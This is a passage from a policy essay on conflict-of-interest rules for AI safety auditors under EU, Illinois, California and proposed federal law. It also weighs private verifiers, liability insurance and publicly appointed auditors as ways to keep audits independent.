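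| California AB 1405 | No | No | No | Section 11549.83(f)(1)(B), on evaluating one's own work |
| California SB 813 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Section 8898.1(c), on criteria that the agency has yet to publish |

Whether the evaluator was paid for its earlier work makes little difference. Under the Digital Services Act, a paid evaluator can't argue that it had not provided a service. In Illinois, money the developer still owed the evaluator might count as a financial interest, but a settled bill probably would not.

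Time changes the answer only under the European rules. After 18 months, the evaluator could audit a platform that still used its filter if it had no other conflict of interest. Someone could still object, because Article 37 lists its specific bans as examples of a general requirement to be independent, but the evaluator would no longer be breaking any of those bans.

Whether California would allow the first auditor to do the audit depends on what the audit covers. If a second auditor assessed whether the March tests were adequate, the first could audit everything else without evaluating its own work, though AB 1405's general ban on relationships that would impair its independence would still apply. That ban could also cover the March advice on release, which is not a system and may not be an assessment. It won't be clear how strictly the state reads these clauses until it starts to enforce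 them.

The result would differ again under certification standards. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify a company's system for managing its AI, meaning its policies and procedures. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it has requirements on impartiality, but they do not say that it addresses auditors that run on the same AI model as the system they audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1, a more general standard, also applies to these bodies and bans them from advising on any management system they certify. If the evaluator's lead had advised the developer on its procedure for approving releases and then joined a certifier, the usual two-year gap would still exclude her from the audit after 18 months. Advice on a filter might not count, because a filter is part of a product rather than a management system.

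### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national version of these audits. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before a House committee. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by licensed verification organisations. PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *HR9925*, adds that these organisations would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules and that GAO would monitor whether the market had enough capacity.

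The bill could also affect Illinois, which lets developers follow a federal law instead of the state's if the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois has no rule on auditors' earlier advice, so a federal law could meet that test without one.

### Who should choose the auditor

The European and Illinois laws let the company under audit choose its auditor, and SB 813 allows the company to pay for the audit. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues this is a basic flaw. If developers can choose among verifiers, a strict one will lose customers to a lenient one, so competition could lower standards.

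The essay also sets out the case for private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of "regulatory markets", wants governments to license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety. Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme and compares it to bank supervision. Supporters think private verifiers can understand the technology better than a government agency and update their standards faster. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help developers in court. California's governor signed SB 813 without the legal protection for certified developers, though the essay describes the bill as a failed attempt.

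Licensing answers the objection only if the government can tell which verifiers are too lenient, which is difficult when serious accidents are rare. Suppose a careless verifier has ten customers, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster in any year. The first disaster would take 20 years on average, and by then the verifier could have taken many customers from its stricter rivals. A government could find out sooner by planting known faults, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, but it would need its own experts.

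AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. For example, if it thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 million claim, it expects to pay $2 million on average and will charge at least that. If a filter would halve the chance, the insurer can offer the developer a discount of up to $1 million for installing it. An auditor that underestimates the same risk may lose some reputation but doesn't have to pay the victims.

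This advantage is real but limited, especially for the disasters these laws are meant to prevent. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 million or $5 billion, so it would have no financial reason to pay for tests aimed only at the larger loss.

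Insurers would also have few past disasters to learn from. A careless insurer could collect premiums for years before a claim showed that it had charged too little. If developers can choose their insurer, they may prefer one that demands fewer tests. Insurers have a reason to resist that pressure because their own money is at risk, but that reason may be weak for an executive who expects to leave long before any claim arrives.

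An insurer's incentives could make it a poor investigator after an accident. If its policy excludes claims where the developer failed to maintain its safeguards, the insurer saves money by finding such a failure. If its engineers approved the filter in March, they may also want to defend that decision by blaming the developer's maintenance. Customers would still need an investigator with no interest in who pays.

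An insurer or regulator could still send the March evaluator back in September to check the evaluator's own tests. The evaluator could even earn the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor. That grade requires only that a party other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable access rights. An insurer might well choose the March evaluator because it would already know the model.

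A public body or pooled fund that appointed auditors for every developer would be better placed to keep auditors from judging work they had advised on. It could check a register of earlier advice, paid and unpaid, and appoint someone else. The developer may know the same history, but it has less reason to act on it if it expects the evaluator it already knows to be lenient.
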